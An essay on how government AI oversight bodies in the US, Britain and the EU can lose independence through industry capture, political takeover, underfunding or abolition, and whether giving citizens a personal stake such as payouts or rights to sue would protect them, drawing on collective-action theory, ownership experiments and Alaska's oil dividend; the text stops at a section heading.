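# Giving the Public a Direct Stake in AI Oversight Bodies to Protect Them from Capture

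## AI oversight bodies and how they lose their independence

An AI oversight body is a public institution that tests, inspects or regulates advanced AI systems and the companies that develop them. Governments began setting up such bodies in 2023. Some examine new models before release, for instance to learn whether they would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Others write technical standards, investigate accidents, or fine companies that break the rules. These bodies are useful only to the extent that they report what they find, including when a company or minister would prefer they didn't.

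Companies have a great deal of money at stake in the findings of AI oversight bodies, and governments have their reputations and industrial plans at stake. One proposal for protecting these bodies is to give each citizen something they would personally lose if the body grew weaker, such as a yearly payment, a right to sue or a right to complain. People who each gain a little from safety rarely organise to protect it, but supporters of the proposal hope that citizens with something of their own to lose will defend an oversight body. Whether this could work depends on what these bodies are and how they are weakened.

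Car safety is an example of mature oversight. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke describes how the US road safety agency runs cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the results, shares them with the public and prescribes national standards. AI testing in the United States has much less support. The body in charge is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). The centre receives $10 million a year and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission is to sign voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards,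 and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking or making chemical weapons. Nothing in that mission lets the centre compel a test, block a release or impose a fine.

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times as much, according to a comparison by the Associated Press. The institute is part of a government department, and ministers set it up without an act of Parliament. It too can test models largely because companies let it. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission. The 2024 AI Act empowers the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, and fine the developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is far more legal power than the other two bodies have, and it gives companies and politicians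 more reason to want a say in how officials use it.

### Four threats

Oversight bodies that lose their independence are usually said to be captured, but people use the term loosely. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules such as licensing because the rules keep newcomers out. Later scholars widened the idea to cover the opposite case, in which an industry gets its rules weakened. They included the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who edited a 2014 collection on preventing capture with the historian David Moss. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, draw on Carpenter and others for a two-part test. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry must have brought it about by influencing policymakers through an identifiable mechanism.

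A regulator is captured only if industry influence leads it to act against the public interest. A bad decision that officials reach by themselves is a mistake, and a company that persuades a regulator to do something that serves the public has only lobbied well. Regulators need industry's technical knowledge, especially in AI, so contact between them is weak evidence of capture. Deciding what serves the public interest is also harder than it looks. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what public-interest goals AI regulation should have, they collected 14 different ones. A charge of capture therefore always includes an opinion about what the policy should have been.

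Industry capture here means that an oversight body's decisions are steered towards the interests of the companies it oversees and away from the public's. Three other threats can do as much damage without any company's help. In a political takeover, the government of the day steers the body's decisions in ways the law does not allow. Starvation means withholding money and staff. Abolition ends the body or its mandate. These threats can overlap. Wei and colleagues list an agency's lack of funds among the possible outcomes of capture, which is accurate when companies have lobbied for it. But a legislature may also starve an agency out of thrift or inattention, and a stricter lobbying law would not prevent that.

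| Threat | What an outsider might see | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Industry capture | Standards that match what companies already do; exemptions for particular firms; enforcement that passes some firms over | The companies' practice was sound, or their evidence convinced the experts |
| Political takeover | Reports that stop appearing or change late; orders from outside the legal chain of command; sudden dismissals | A lawful change of priorities after an election |
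| Starvation | A flat budget while duties grow; vacant posts; caps on hiring | Cuts across the whole government; duties that moved elsewhere |
| Abolition | Repeal; a merger into another office; a new name with a smaller mandate | A reorganisation that keeps the staff, powers and tasks |

Most mistakes happen in the right-hand column. Suppose voters elect a party that promised lighter regulation, and its ministers use their ordinary powers to write lighter rules. Opponents may be right to think the rules dangerous, but that doesn't show capture or takeover. They would need an order that exceeded the government's powers to show takeover, or evidence that companies caused the change to show capture. Finding that evidence usually means learning who asked for the change and whether it would have happened anyway. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations made during a debate can be premature, and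 they doubt the sincerity of some, since companies also allege capture when it suits their interests.

### What experts reported about company influence

Because most lobbying happens in private, Wei and colleagues relied on 17 interviews, which they conducted in January and February 2024 and which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees worked in government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States, with a few in Britain and the EU. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

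Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering what officials discuss and how they frame it, for example by persuading them to regulate the businesses that use a model rather than its developer. Thirteen interviewees mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and panels. Ten described influence over academics through funding and the promotion of particular researchers. Nine mentioned information management, in which companies choose what officials see. This is most relevant to a testing body without legal powers, because what it learns about a model depends on the access the developer grants. Only one interviewee mentioned deliberate procedural delay.

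These experts mostly feared weak regulation or none at all. Few supported Stigler's account, in which big firms use strict rules against small ones. Three interviewees discussed the use of policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant in a business with "billion-dollar training runs". A former congressional staffer described a possibility between these two, in which large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that the rules cost them nothing extra and their competitors have to catch up.

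Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. The counts show what well-placed people believed when prompted, before the United States, Britain or the EU had begun enforcing rules for such systems. They don't measure how much any mechanism changed a decision. Similarly, the lobbying figures that Wei and colleagues collected are good evidence that industry had access to policymakers, but much weaker evidence that this access got results. The number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of those active in 2023. That year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

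None of the experts interviewed in 2024 suggested that companies were then trying to achieve capture through governance structures, meaning the design, funding and mandates of the agencies themselves. That finding is now out of date, because by autumn 2026 such structures were under discussion. *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the President announced this White House task force a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force is to put into practice an accord between the White House and six leading developers, and its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The interviewees had described limiting regulation to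 self-regulation as one outcome of capture. Still, the companies do not all push for weaker oversight. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support.

### The American centre, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration created the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, and it carried out a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. NIST (2025) announced that the center would serve as "industry's primary point of contact" within the government.

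Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, saw the institute's change into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as milder than capture. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. The centre's work over the next ten months mostly supports that view. It kept evaluating models, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published work on how to measure AI systems properly. The change in emphasis came from an elected government, acting through the minister responsible. But the centre now also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and Wei and colleagues note that agencies with two mandates sometimes achieve only one.

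In 2026, CAISI's problems became harder to explain as a change of emphasis. A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

In the same months, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. This claim comes from *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), which relayed another outlet's account based on several unnamed people. In August members of Congress began asking why reports had stopped. The Associated Press later overstated the change when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing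 its research". NIST's list of publications includes later assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training. If the June account is right, the order covered one kind of report, but it is the kind legislators would most want to read. National security could be the real reason for withholding these reports or a pretext, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing what the centre found.

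On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to give the centre a firmer base by writing it into law, under yet another name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 and that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. A second amendment, to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre may hire, was also withdrawn. When the Associated Press described the centre in November, the allocation was still $10 million.

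By then the White House had set up a task force alongside the centre. Trump announced it in early October with four leaders but, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, it has no statutory authority. Ten days after the announcement, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration to ask for mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect people still at the centre. Critics feared that someone might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought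 that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

The centre has remained active since. On 24 November it released a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, and measuring it is central to judging whether a model makes weapons easier to build. However, publishing evaluation methods doesn't show the public how a particular model performed.

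Budget starvation is the best documented of the four threats here, since the bill's own sponsor thought that even double the budget would fall short. Political takeover is plausible, but the evidence consists of anonymous accounts and a series of departures. Takeover means steering the centre outside the powers that the law gives the government, which is hard to identify when the centre has no statute of its own and therefore few legal limits to overstep. The lack of a statute also leaves the centre open to abolition. A Commerce Secretary was able to rename it in 2025, and a later one could close it. The evidence for industry capture so far lacks a link to company influence. The proposed self-regulatory body might provide that link, depending on who would supervise it and what work would remain for the centre.

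### Fixed terms, protection from dismissal and separate funding

Lawmakers have traditionally protected agencies from pressure by giving their leaders fixed terms, barring the president from dismissing them without cause, and sometimes funding the agency outside the yearly budget. The centre's directors had no such protection from dismissal, unlike the members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners anyway, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

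The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, and that because officers who use this power act on the President's behalf, the President must be able to remove them at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent for independent commissions, in which the Court had treated the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. The new majority found that an agency clearly uses executive power when it issues binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues in the government's name.

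The majority argued on democratic grounds that officers answer to the President, who answers to the people, so an official whom nobody can dismiss is beyond voters' control. Roberts added that independence from the President often just makes an agency more subservient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the founders' views on dismissal were much more mixed than the majority acknowledged. US law now treats the President's power to dismiss officers of agencies like the FTC as accountability, though opponents fear it as political takeover.

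The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions now likely serve at the President's pleasure. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld the protection of the bank's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case. The historical reasoning would not protect a new AI agency, which has no connection to the national banks of the early republic.

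The Court left some room for protecting the heads of offices that exercise no executive power from dismissal, but it declined to say where the boundary lies. The President could almost certainly dismiss at will the leaders of an AI regulator that could fine developers or stop a release. A body that only tests models by agreement and publishes the results might have an argument for protection, although no court has accepted it. American law may allow independence mainly to the bodies with the least power. The Court also did not decide whether the President can personally dismiss lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints, which matters for anyone running a testing centre deep inside a department.

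Congress still has other tools. It can require the Senate's consent to more appointments, bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members, or require a supermajority vote, which would give the minority a veto on a commission balanced between the parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that such measures may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. That would be a serious problem for a body that has to test a model before its release date. Procedural rules look more promising, since the Court has never questioned Congress's power to lay down general rules for how agencies do their work. For example, Congress could impose a statutory duty to publish test results by a deadline. If the centre had been under such a duty in June 2026, officials could not have stopped its reports without breaking the law.

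An agency funded by fees or another fixed source does not depend on a yearly budget vote. *Slaughter* concerned dismissal and left such funding arrangements alone. But separate funding protects an agency less when the president can replace its head at will, because the president can pick someone who declines to ask for the money. The acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did this in February 2025.

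## The argument that a public stake protects an institution

Fixed terms, protection from dismissal and separate funding are meant to keep an agency out of politicians' control. A public stake instead gives each citizen something to lose personally if the agency grows weaker. Its supporters hope that politicians who interfere will then lose votes.

A public stake can take four forms. A payout is a regular payment to every citizen, tied to a fund or a regulation, like the yearly dividend Alaska pays residents from its oil fund. A right to sue lets private people go to court when a public body neglects a legal duty. A right to complain lets them take a grievance to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates public bodies but usually can't give them orders. Representation gives the public a public advocate, which is a funded office or group with the right to argue the public's case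 in a regulator's proceedings.

For an AI oversight body, a payout might come from fees on developers, so that closing the body would also end the payout. If officials skipped a test that the law required before a model's release, a citizen with a right to sue could ask a court to order it. Someone who had warned the body about a dangerous model and received no reply could complain to the ombudsman. An advocate would read the companies' submissions and respond to them at hearings that most citizens would never know about.

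People can favour an agency without losing anything when it closes, so popularity is different from having a stake. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) reports that 96% of Americans regard Social Security, the federal pension programme, as valuable, and that 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats oppose cutting its benefits. But most Americans also draw a pension or pay towards one, so these figures can't show how well popularity alone would protect the programme. Survey answers also take little effort to give and may not predict what people do. In *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012), 99% of the Indonesian villagers surveyed said they planned to vote in a coming local election, while average turnout in the country's local elections was about 69%.

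Assets that the state owns in the public's name don't count either. A national oil company may legally belong to everyone, yet few citizens notice when it has a bad year. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes legal ownership of public money, which is the same for every citizen of a country, from psychological ownership, the feeling that some of it is one's own. Politicians can weaken that feeling by describing public assets as theirs. Uganda's President Museveni, for example, has called the country's oil reserves "my oil".

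Transparency alone doesn't give people a stake in an agency's survival. An agency could publish every test result and still have nobody who would mind if it disappeared. But a public stake probably still requires transparency, since people can't defend an agency unless they know it is under threat.

### Five premises

The case for a public stake rests on five claims:

1. Oversight bodies lose their independence because the people who benefit from them are many and unorganised.
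2. A personal stake makes people notice a threat and act on it.
3. The people who act defend the institution, and not only the benefit they get from it.
4. Their interest runs the same way as the institution's mission.
5. Their pressure does not spoil the institution's judgement.

Some failures would do more harm than others. If people with a stake don't act, the government will have wasted some money. If they act only to protect their payments, the office may keep paying them after it has stopped testing anything. A mistake about premise 4 or 5 could leave an oversight body worse off than before, because millions of motivated people would be pushing it in the wrong direction.

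### Why five companies organise and 340 million people don't

Suppose a testing rule is worth $100 in reduced risk to each of 340 million Americans and costs each of five AI companies $2 billion. The public gains $34 billion and the companies lose $10 billion, so the country is better off with the rule. Now suppose one company can raise the chance of repeal by five percentage points by spending $50 million on lobbying. Its expected gain is $100 million, so the campaign is worth paying for even if the other four companies contribute nothing.

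For a citizen, by contrast, an evening spent writing to a legislator might cost $20 worth of time. A purely self-interested person would find that worthwhile only if it raised the rule's chance of survival by at least 20 percentage points. If the letter raises the chance by only one in a million, it is worth a hundredth of a cent to its writer, though it is worth $34,000 to the public as a whole.

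The economist Mancur Olson turned this difficulty into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational members of a large group will not voluntarily pursue their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, if the supply of a shared good is inadequate, one person's contribution won't make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person can enjoy it without contributing.

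Olson argued that larger groups do worse because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for everyone, and organising more people costs more. The five companies form what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which at least one member would gain even if it paid the whole bill. The citizens are a "latent" group, which acts only under compulsion or when contributors receive a reward that others don't. Olson called such a reward a selective incentive. For instance, American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help in defending malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product.

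Lobbying records from the late 1940s fitted the theory. Olson counted 825 business organisations among the 1,247 in a congressional index of lobbies. Many trade associations were very small, and in the metal products industry 153 of 421 had fewer than 20 members. Wei and colleagues documented that industry dominates American AI lobbying, which suggests that little has changed.

However, Olson's theory predicts less than its admirers sometimes claim. He thought that single industries had disproportionate power over matters that mainly concerned themselves, such as tariffs and tax loopholes. He saw business as a whole as another latent group, which had failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare. AI companies should therefore do best on questions that few others follow, such as the staffing of a testing centre, and worse once AI safety becomes a national dispute. Olson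 also thought the theory was of little use for studying philanthropic organisations. Donors and campaigners who care about AI safety already fund lobbying that the theory wouldn't predict from ordinary citizens.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson allowed more room for such exceptions by sorting regulation according to who bears the burdens and who gains. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the 1980 collection that Wilson edited, describes the four kinds of politics that result.

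| | Benefits concentrated on a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Interest-group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

The testing rule is an example of entrepreneurial politics, named for the campaigners or legislators who rally a scattered public, often after an accident or scandal, and get a law passed over the objections of organised companies. The United States, for example, has an Environmental Protection Agency even though polluters are much better organised than the people who breathe the polluted air. Protecting the public's interest is harder after the scandal has faded, when the companies still attend every meeting.

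Wilson thought the usual theory of capture was far too simple and wrote that a single theory of regulatory politics would be "about as helpful as a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". The 1980 collection traced agencies' decisions to their staff's professional training and career plans as well as to outside pressure. DeLong also reports an objection to the four-way table from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. AI oversight is an extreme case, since the $100 in the example is invented and nobody can say what one person gains when an accident is avoided.

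Premise 1 explains convincingly why oversight bodies have so few defenders, but less convincingly why they fall. Better organised citizens might have made a president hesitate to dismiss trade commissioners, but they would not have changed the Supreme Court's view that the President may do so at will.

### How a stake might overcome free riding

A payout does not remove the free-rider problem that Olson described. If other people save the payment, someone who did nothing to help still receives it. A $100 cheque, like $100 worth of safety, therefore gives its recipient almost no selfish reason to write a letter. Supporters of payouts need another reason to expect people to act. They can point out that a missing cheque is easier to notice than a slightly higher risk, or that existing organisations could use the loss of the payment to recruit members.

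The other forms of stake deal with free riding more directly. Someone who complains to an ombudsman gets their own case examined, while a neighbour who stays silent doesn't. A right to sue lets one determined person act without waiting for millions of others, particularly if the law makes the losing side pay the legal costs. A public advocate is funded by compulsory contributions, usually taxes or a levy, rather than voluntary ones, and citizens don't need to take any action themselves. Game theorists have modelled such an advocate as a third party that watches the regulator on the public's behalf.

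De la Cuesta and colleagues offer a psychological reason why a payout might still work. People who feel that public money is theirs expect more from it, so they are angrier when an official wastes or steals it, and they find it satisfying to punish the official. Only those who take part get this satisfaction, so it works as a selective incentive even for people who know their own protest won't change the result.

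### Policies that create their own defenders

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the effect of existing policies on later politics. Paul Pierson, who developed the idea in the 1990s, argued that a large programme gives its beneficiaries a reason to organise and some of the means. Social Security is the standard American example, and President Franklin Roosevelt appears to have intended the effect.

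In the summer of 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration who was working on a Treasury study, told Roosevelt that it had been a mistake to finance Social Security from payroll taxes. Roosevelt conceded the economics but replied that the contributions were there to give people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". The quotations come from Gulick's own note for the files, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Luther Gulick Memorandum*. The note is one man's record of a conversation six years after the programme became law, so it is better evidence of how Roosevelt explained the choice than of why Congress accepted it.

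No politician has scrapped the programme since. Workers' legal right to their pensions turned out to be weaker than Roosevelt suggested. The Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that they have no contractual claim to their benefits, and in 1983 Congress raised the retirement age for later generations. The payroll taxes did more to make workers feel they had earned their pensions than to secure a legal right to them, and politicians who want to cut benefits still have to contend with that feeling.

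Older Americans' political behavior is consistent with this account. According to a Scholars Strategy Network brief on *How Policies Make Citizens*, a book by the political scientist Andrea Campbell, older people with low and middle incomes are more likely than wealthy ones to vote, donate to campaigns and write to their representatives when Social Security is at issue, although the rich usually take part in politics more. This reversal makes sense if the pension itself drives people to act, since poorer pensioners depend on it most. Letter-writing by older people also surged in the 1980s, when Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for the elderly, came under threat.

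*Bringing the Constituents Back In*, a study of Americans' letters to Congress in the 1950s, concludes that the repeated expansion of Social Security helped create groups who felt entitled to make claims on the government, but that it also resulted partly from such groups' demands. A new AI agency that nobody has asked for would start without that existing demand.

It would also offer much less. The average retired worker receives a pension of about $2,000 a month, after paying in for decades. A payout of $100 a year would be far easier to give up. Even that would cost $34 billion a year, which is 3,400 times the American testing centre's budget and more than testing fees could raise. A payout large enough to matter would need a source of money far bigger than the oversight body, and people might come to defend that source rather than the body.

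Reforms can last without a mass of beneficiaries. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik examines what happens to major American reforms after they pass, and argues that those that last destroy an existing policy subsystem, the settled arrangement of agencies, committees and interest groups around an issue. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that the book deals with reforms made for the general public without powerful groups behind them, and draws the lesson that they survive best if they change institutions or the way policy is made. In airline deregulation, for example, which Patashnik covers, Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, so airlines that preferred the old rules could no longer lobby it.

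This lesson is awkward for AI oversight, where the aim is to preserve a regulator, but it suggests an alternative to a public stake. Emissions trading, which the book also covers, gave companies permits that would lose their value if the scheme ended. An AI oversight body might likewise be better protected by a few organised groups with a lot to lose, such as insurers that rely on its tests or developers that have already paid to comply, than by 340 million people with small individual stakes.

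### Experiments on ownership

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether people watch officials more closely when public money feels like their own, though they can't assign pension systems at random. In 2010 Paler's canvassers visited 1,863 adults in 93 villages in Blora, an oil-rich district of Java, during the three months before a local election. Participants earned a little money and used it to plan a household budget. A tax group earned 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) and handed back 4,000 as a simulated tax, while the rest earned 10,000 and paid nothing, so everyone kept 10,000. The canvasser then laid out 10,000 rupiah to represent the district government's income per head, and stressed either the share from taxes or the share from oil, gas and central government transfers.

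The tax made people a little more curious about how the district spent its budget. In the taxed group 81% wanted to learn more, compared with 76% in the untaxed group. But the tax did not make people more likely to send the district government feedback. Each participant received a postcard for saying either that they were satisfied or that the government should do better, and mailing it took a walk of about ten minutes on average. The return rate was 78% with the tax and 79% without it.

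Paler also scored the postcards by subtracting the share of satisfied replies from the share that demanded improvement. A randomly chosen half of the participants had learned that only about 30% of the district's budget went on direct programmes and services for citizens. The tax raised the score by six points, but only among the other half. Among people who paid no tax, learning about the budget raised both interest in it and the score by seven points. Information therefore moved people at least as much as the tax did, and publishing a budget is much cheaper than creating a stake in it.

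De la Cuesta and colleagues came closer to testing a payout, because some of their participants paid nothing and were told that part of the money was theirs. In games played in Kampala in 2017, a "Leader" received ten units of money and decided how much to pass on to a "Citizen". Beforehand, each of the 1,032 Citizens named the smallest transfer they would accept. If the Leader gave less, the Citizen paid one unit to make the Leader lose four. Every round paired the Citizen with a different Leader, so Citizens could not gain in later rounds by punishing.

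Citizens who had paid half their earnings into the fund demanded about 0.42 units more than those who had paid no tax. Hearing that five of the ten units were their own share of oil money raised citizens' demands by 0.44 units, and a similar message about foreign aid raised them by 0.40. These increases are modest, since the average demand was between 4.3 and 5.4 units. Telling people that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans had practically no effect. The difference between the two oil messages supports the distinction between a stake and an asset held in the public's name. A reanalysis of similar games in Ghana in 2016 also found that a tax increased both feelings of ownership and punishment.

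The researchers then tried the idea outside the laboratory, in a survey of 2,514 Ugandans. Some heard how much aid or oil money their village and household would have received if the government had divided it equally, and planned how they would have spent their share. Afterwards they could direct a donation to an anti-corruption group instead of a health charity, send a message to a national official, or pay about three US cents for a text message asking for information. Among the heads of household analysed, the exercise clearly raised feelings of ownership, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their combined score for political action rose by only 0.04 standard deviations for aid and 0.02 for oil, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

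De la Cuesta and colleagues put more weight on the results for people who felt they had little political influence, whose action score rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. But this estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers had predicted that people confident in their influence would respond more. They also estimate that the feeling of ownership slightly increased action, but that something else in the exercise offset the increase. They suggest that learning about such huge sums may have disheartened people. They may be right, but a real campaign for a public stake would have to mention the sums too.

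Related studies disagree about whether people need to have contributed money themselves. In earlier games in Uganda, Martin, one of the researchers behind *Owning It*, found that taxation increased willingness to punish leaders by 12%, and by 30% among those with the most experience of paying taxes. But *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), which used representative samples in Ghana and Uganda, found no such advantage for taxes. If that is right, a payout could work without contributions like those for Social Security, though it would still have to be visible. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, argue that taxes hidden in prices may mobilise far less pressure than taxes people pay directly, and the same could well be true of benefits hidden in prices.

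None of these experiments can show that a stake produces lasting political action. *Owning It* measured every outcome shortly after the treatment and cites only one other study in which the effects of giving people information once lasted at least a month, but an oversight body needs defenders for decades. The participants also acted alone and in private, whereas defending an agency takes people acting together. In the games, the Leader's greed was plain to see and punishment always worked. A citizen who suspects that a company has softened a test report can't be sure that it did, or that complaining will have any effect. Nobody in the games tried to change the Citizens' minds, while a real government could persuade people that the money isn't theirs or buy off those who complain loudest.

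### What people with a stake would defend

The Citizens in the Kampala game were defending money. The game had no auditor or inspector for them to protect or abandon, so it is not enough to support Premise 3. In February 2025 the agency that runs Social Security announced that it would cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, while pensions stayed as they were. A government that wanted to weaken an AI oversight body could likewise keep making the payments while cutting the testers. Rights to sue and complain are harder to separate from the institution, because they concern how it does its work.

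Whether premise 4 holds depends largely on where the benefit comes from. If citizens receive a share of AI companies' profits, they lose money when an oversight body delays a profitable model, which gives them a reason to side with the company. A payout from fines is hardly better, because citizens would gain from violations. A fixed payment that stops when required tests stop would fit the oversight body's mission better, as long as people understood the condition and officials couldn't meet it with worthless tests.

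Premise 5 raises an older problem, since regulators already pay too much attention to whatever would look worst. In the cases DeLong summarises from Wilson's collection, officials at the US drug regulator were much more afraid of approving a medicine that later proved harmful than of delaying one that could have saved lives. The public can see the victims of a bad drug but rarely learns who died waiting for a good one. Fear of ridicule had a similar effect at the Environmental Protection Agency, which would not seriously consider charging companies for their discharges because opponents would have said it was selling licences to pollute. Citizens with a personal stake would watch an AI oversight body more closely, but they would still see mistakes with visible victims more often than mistakes whose victims are hard to identify.

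## Alaska's oil dividend and what its recipients defended

Alaska has paid nearly every resident, children included, a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The governor who pushed the dividend through wanted recipients to guard the fund against politicians, so Alaska is a long-running test of premises 2 and 3. The test is favourable to those premises because taking money from the fund also threatens the dividend, whereas a government could cut an AI testing centre's budget and keep paying dividends.

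### Who can spend which part of the fund

The Alaska Permanent Fund owns shares, bonds, property and other investments around the world. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state body that manages it, valued it at $89.3 billion at the end of April 2026. The corporation invests all the money together, but the law divides it into two accounts.

The principal holds the savings. Alaska's constitution requires at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments to go into the principal, and allows the state to use the principal only for investments that produce income. The earnings reserve holds the profits, such as interest, rent and gains from selling assets. Legislators can spend the reserve on any public purpose by a simple majority. The constitution doesn't require them to move any of the reserve into the principal to make up for inflation, so they decide each year whether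 to do it.

The dividend comes out of the earnings reserve. Under the formula that Alaska followed until 2016, eligible residents received equal shares of half the fund's earnings, averaged over five years. In *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2010), Goldsmith, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, reports payments ranging from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008, which included $1,200 that the legislature added for fuel costs. The constitution does not mention the dividend, and Goldsmith writes that the dividend's "only guarantee is its political popularity".

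### Governor Hammond's plan

Jay Hammond was governor of Alaska from 1974 to 1982, and his unfinished memoir appears in *The Governor's Solution* (Moss 2012). In 1969 the state had sold drilling leases for $900 million, several times its yearly budget. The money was gone by the mid-1970s, and many Alaskans thought legislators had wasted it. Hammond wanted to save part of the later oil income and surround it with "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would resist any spending that cut their payments. Subsidised loans and pet projects already had organised supporters, but the public that paid for them was not organised. Hammond hoped to "pit collective greed against selective greed". In effect, he used a payout to address Olson's free-rider problem.

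Hammond had learned that people don't defend a benefit they have forgotten. When he doubled the state's tax on natural gas, he offered residents $150 each off their income tax in return, but later found that almost nobody remembered the tax break. He wanted the next benefit to be a cheque sent to everyone.

The fund had constitutional protection before it paid dividends. Hammond had promoted the idea of a fund for fifteen years, but when the legislature created one by ordinary law, he vetoed it because he expected special interests to raid it. Legislators then put a constitutional amendment on the ballot, and voters approved it in 1976 by two to one.

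The dividend had much less support. Cliff Groh, who helped design it as a young legislative aide, recalls in KTOO's *Alaska, Inc* that cash payments were one of many proposed uses for the fund, along with dams and day-care centres. Most legislators opposed Hammond's dividend bill. He threatened to call them back into session the day they adjourned, and to strip their favourite projects from the budget if they kept the bill in committee. The US Supreme Court struck down his first version, which paid long-term residents more, and in 1982 the legislature replaced it with an equal payment of $1,000.

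Clem Tillion, the state senate president who got the bill passed, confirms that Hammond saw the dividend as a way to build a constituency for the fund. Tillion says they wanted people to be "aware that it's their money", which is close to the feeling of ownership that de la Cuesta and colleagues studied. Hammond, Tillion and Groh all worked for the dividend, so their accounts are better evidence of what it was meant to do than of whether it worked.

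### The vote of 1999

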